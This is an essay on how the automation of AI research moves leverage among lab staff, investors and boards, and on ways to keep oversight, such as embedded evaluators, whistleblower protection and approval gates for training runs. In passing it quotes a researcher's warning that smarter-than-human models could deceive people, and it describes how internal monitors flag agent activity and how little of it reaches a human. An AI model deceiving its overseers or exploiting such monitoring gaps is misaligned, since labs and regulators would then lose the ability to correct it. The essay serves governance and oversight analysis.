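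People who leave also take knowledge with them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. A researcher who knows those details could greatly help a rival, so Anthropic has a reason to keep that person even if AI can do the job. But someone who resigns because AI is moving too fast would hardly want to threaten to help a rival speed up.

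What employees know about their lab remains useful to regulators and journalists even as research is automated. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and relied on two researchers in particular to collect and explain data. If labs keep their strongest models to themselves, outsiders can't test those models and will depend even more on what staff tell them.

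Visible danger could also unite staff. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". She also reported that recent advances had shocked researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But alarmed staff would still have to agree on a demand, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Mills's sources had not agreed on one.

Automation probably weakens most researchers' threat to leave, while making a few reviewers and research leaders harder to do without. Staff who expect to lose leverage have good reason to use it soon. They would also do better to ask for lasting rights, such as regular access to the board, than for a single six-week delay they may not be able to win again.

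### Investors and the cost of computing power

Automation moves a lab's spending from salaries to chips, so the lab depends more on the people who fund or supply them. By mid-August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were each using AI that would cost a customer more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days that comes to $1.75 million, more than the $1.5 million in shares that OpenAI's average employee received in 2025. OpenAI pays less than its customers do for the same computing power, but agents can still quickly become a major expense.

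If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, leverage could also move to suppliers. When people do all the labour, a supplier that withdraws 20% of the lab's chips slows research by about 11%, the same as if 20% of the researchers left. If AI agents running on those same chips do all the labour, a walkout by the researchers would not slow research, but losing 20% of the chips would cut both labour and experiments by 20%, and research would slow by 20%.

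Investors have the most influence when a lab asks them for money. Anthropic has little need to raise money for now, though its commitments to suppliers may eventually force it to. OpenAI has less freedom, because it was still losing money in 2025 and has delayed its own listing, as NPR reports. Faster research also lets a lab make more progress between funding rounds. If the pace doubles, a lab that raises enough money for two years can make what used to be four years' worth of progress while ignoring investors.

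A larger prize also attracts other investors, so when a fund turns down shares in a lab over safety, it gives up its part of the prize and another fund will usually buy the shares. Refusals would matter more if a lab needed hundreds of billions of dollars at once, because few investors can provide that much. But those investors would still have to agree on a safety demand and keep to it while each was tempted to make a separate deal.

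Anthropic's listing was an early test for investors. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. In a later filing, according to Rodriguez, it said it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares. Some may not have noticed the statement, and others probably saw faster progress as a reason to buy.

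### What directors can still see and stop

Automation leaves a board's legal power intact and may make it easier to use, because staff can't easily overturn a board's decision if the company can survive without them. Directors therefore have a better chance than employees or investors of forcing a change as the sums at stake grow, provided they hear about a problem in time.

Employees, investors and boards have less time to act than they used to. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If its board met once a quarter, a training run could easily have started and finished between two meetings. Progress is also twice as fast as before, so as much changes between quarterly meetings as used to change in six months.

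The unreleased models produced much of the acceleration that METR measured. A board that votes only on public releases has no say over a model while the lab uses it internally to build the next one. Directors who want that say would also have to vote on large training runs and internal use.

A board that pauses one project may speed up another unless it also decides what happens to the chips. When concerns grew about the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra, the company cut the chips it allotted to that family of models by 59.2% in a week, but KultureGeek reports that much of the computing power went to other models.

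Directors depend on managers for most of what they know. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. A director hears a summary of what a few employees concluded from that sample, and may never learn what the monitors missed.

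Managers can also be accurate and still leave directors with the wrong impression. In August Anthropic reported publicly that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data. A director told only "less than two" might see no reason to call an urgent meeting, though hearing "1.97" would probably give them one.

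METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. By the time METR published this view in November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Directors who relied only on management's reports would have missed these doubts.

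### Ways to preserve leverage

Lawmakers could protect staff who warn evaluators about dangerous internal models, or who warn the public when other channels have failed. Current whistleblower law leaves many such warnings unprotected. Protecting them would preserve the influence staff have through what they know, which AI can't replace as easily as their labour. But automation may leave fewer people with that knowledge, making whistleblowers easier to identify. A company would struggle to find who revealed a test result if 400 employees knew it, but could question all of them in a day if only 12 did. A court may also take years to compensate a dismissed employee, and a lab can finish several models in that time.

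Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could see problems sooner. Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the automation index. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some precedent for this, an assessment in the first half of 2026 that gave outsiders access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

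The labs can still limit what evaluators see and publish. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access for only ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on companies for access and computing credit, as METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges. A lab that dislikes an evaluator's findings could therefore offer less of both next time.

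A stronger agreement would let evaluators send their full findings to the board and a regulator, whatever the lab removes from the public version. This would address McCandlish's concern about helping rivals, because the details would stay confidential. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested going further and having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material. Either way, evaluators can only inform people with the power to act, who may decide to do nothing.

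Safety staff could also report to the board without executives in the room, so that directors hear test results and disagreements that managers might leave out or soften. Staff would need protection to speak freely, since OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Balesni, who had taken a proposal to a director, may have made others wary. A board could require managers to get its approval before dismissing anyone who reports to it.

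Staff can be wrong, and OpenAI's directors acted in 2023 on claims they had not fully checked. Directors who hear directly from staff also need independent experts to test those claims, and they need to meet often enough to act on what the experts find.

Labs could also stop tying pay to the share price. A safety researcher on a fixed salary loses no money from a delay and has no unvested shares to lose by resigning. A lab that needs fewer people because of automation could afford this more easily. But fixed salaries wouldn't change the incentives of Anthropic's existing staff, who already own or expect billions of dollars in shares, and recruits might prefer a rival that offered them shares. Fixed salaries also wouldn't make a walkout more disruptive when AI can do the work.

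A lab could deal with that problem more directly by requiring named safety researchers to approve each large training run or new internal use of a model before it begins. Their refusal would stop the work even if AI could do every other part of their jobs. Managers could get around this rule by appointing more agreeable people or rewriting it, so the board would have to control both the appointments and the rule.
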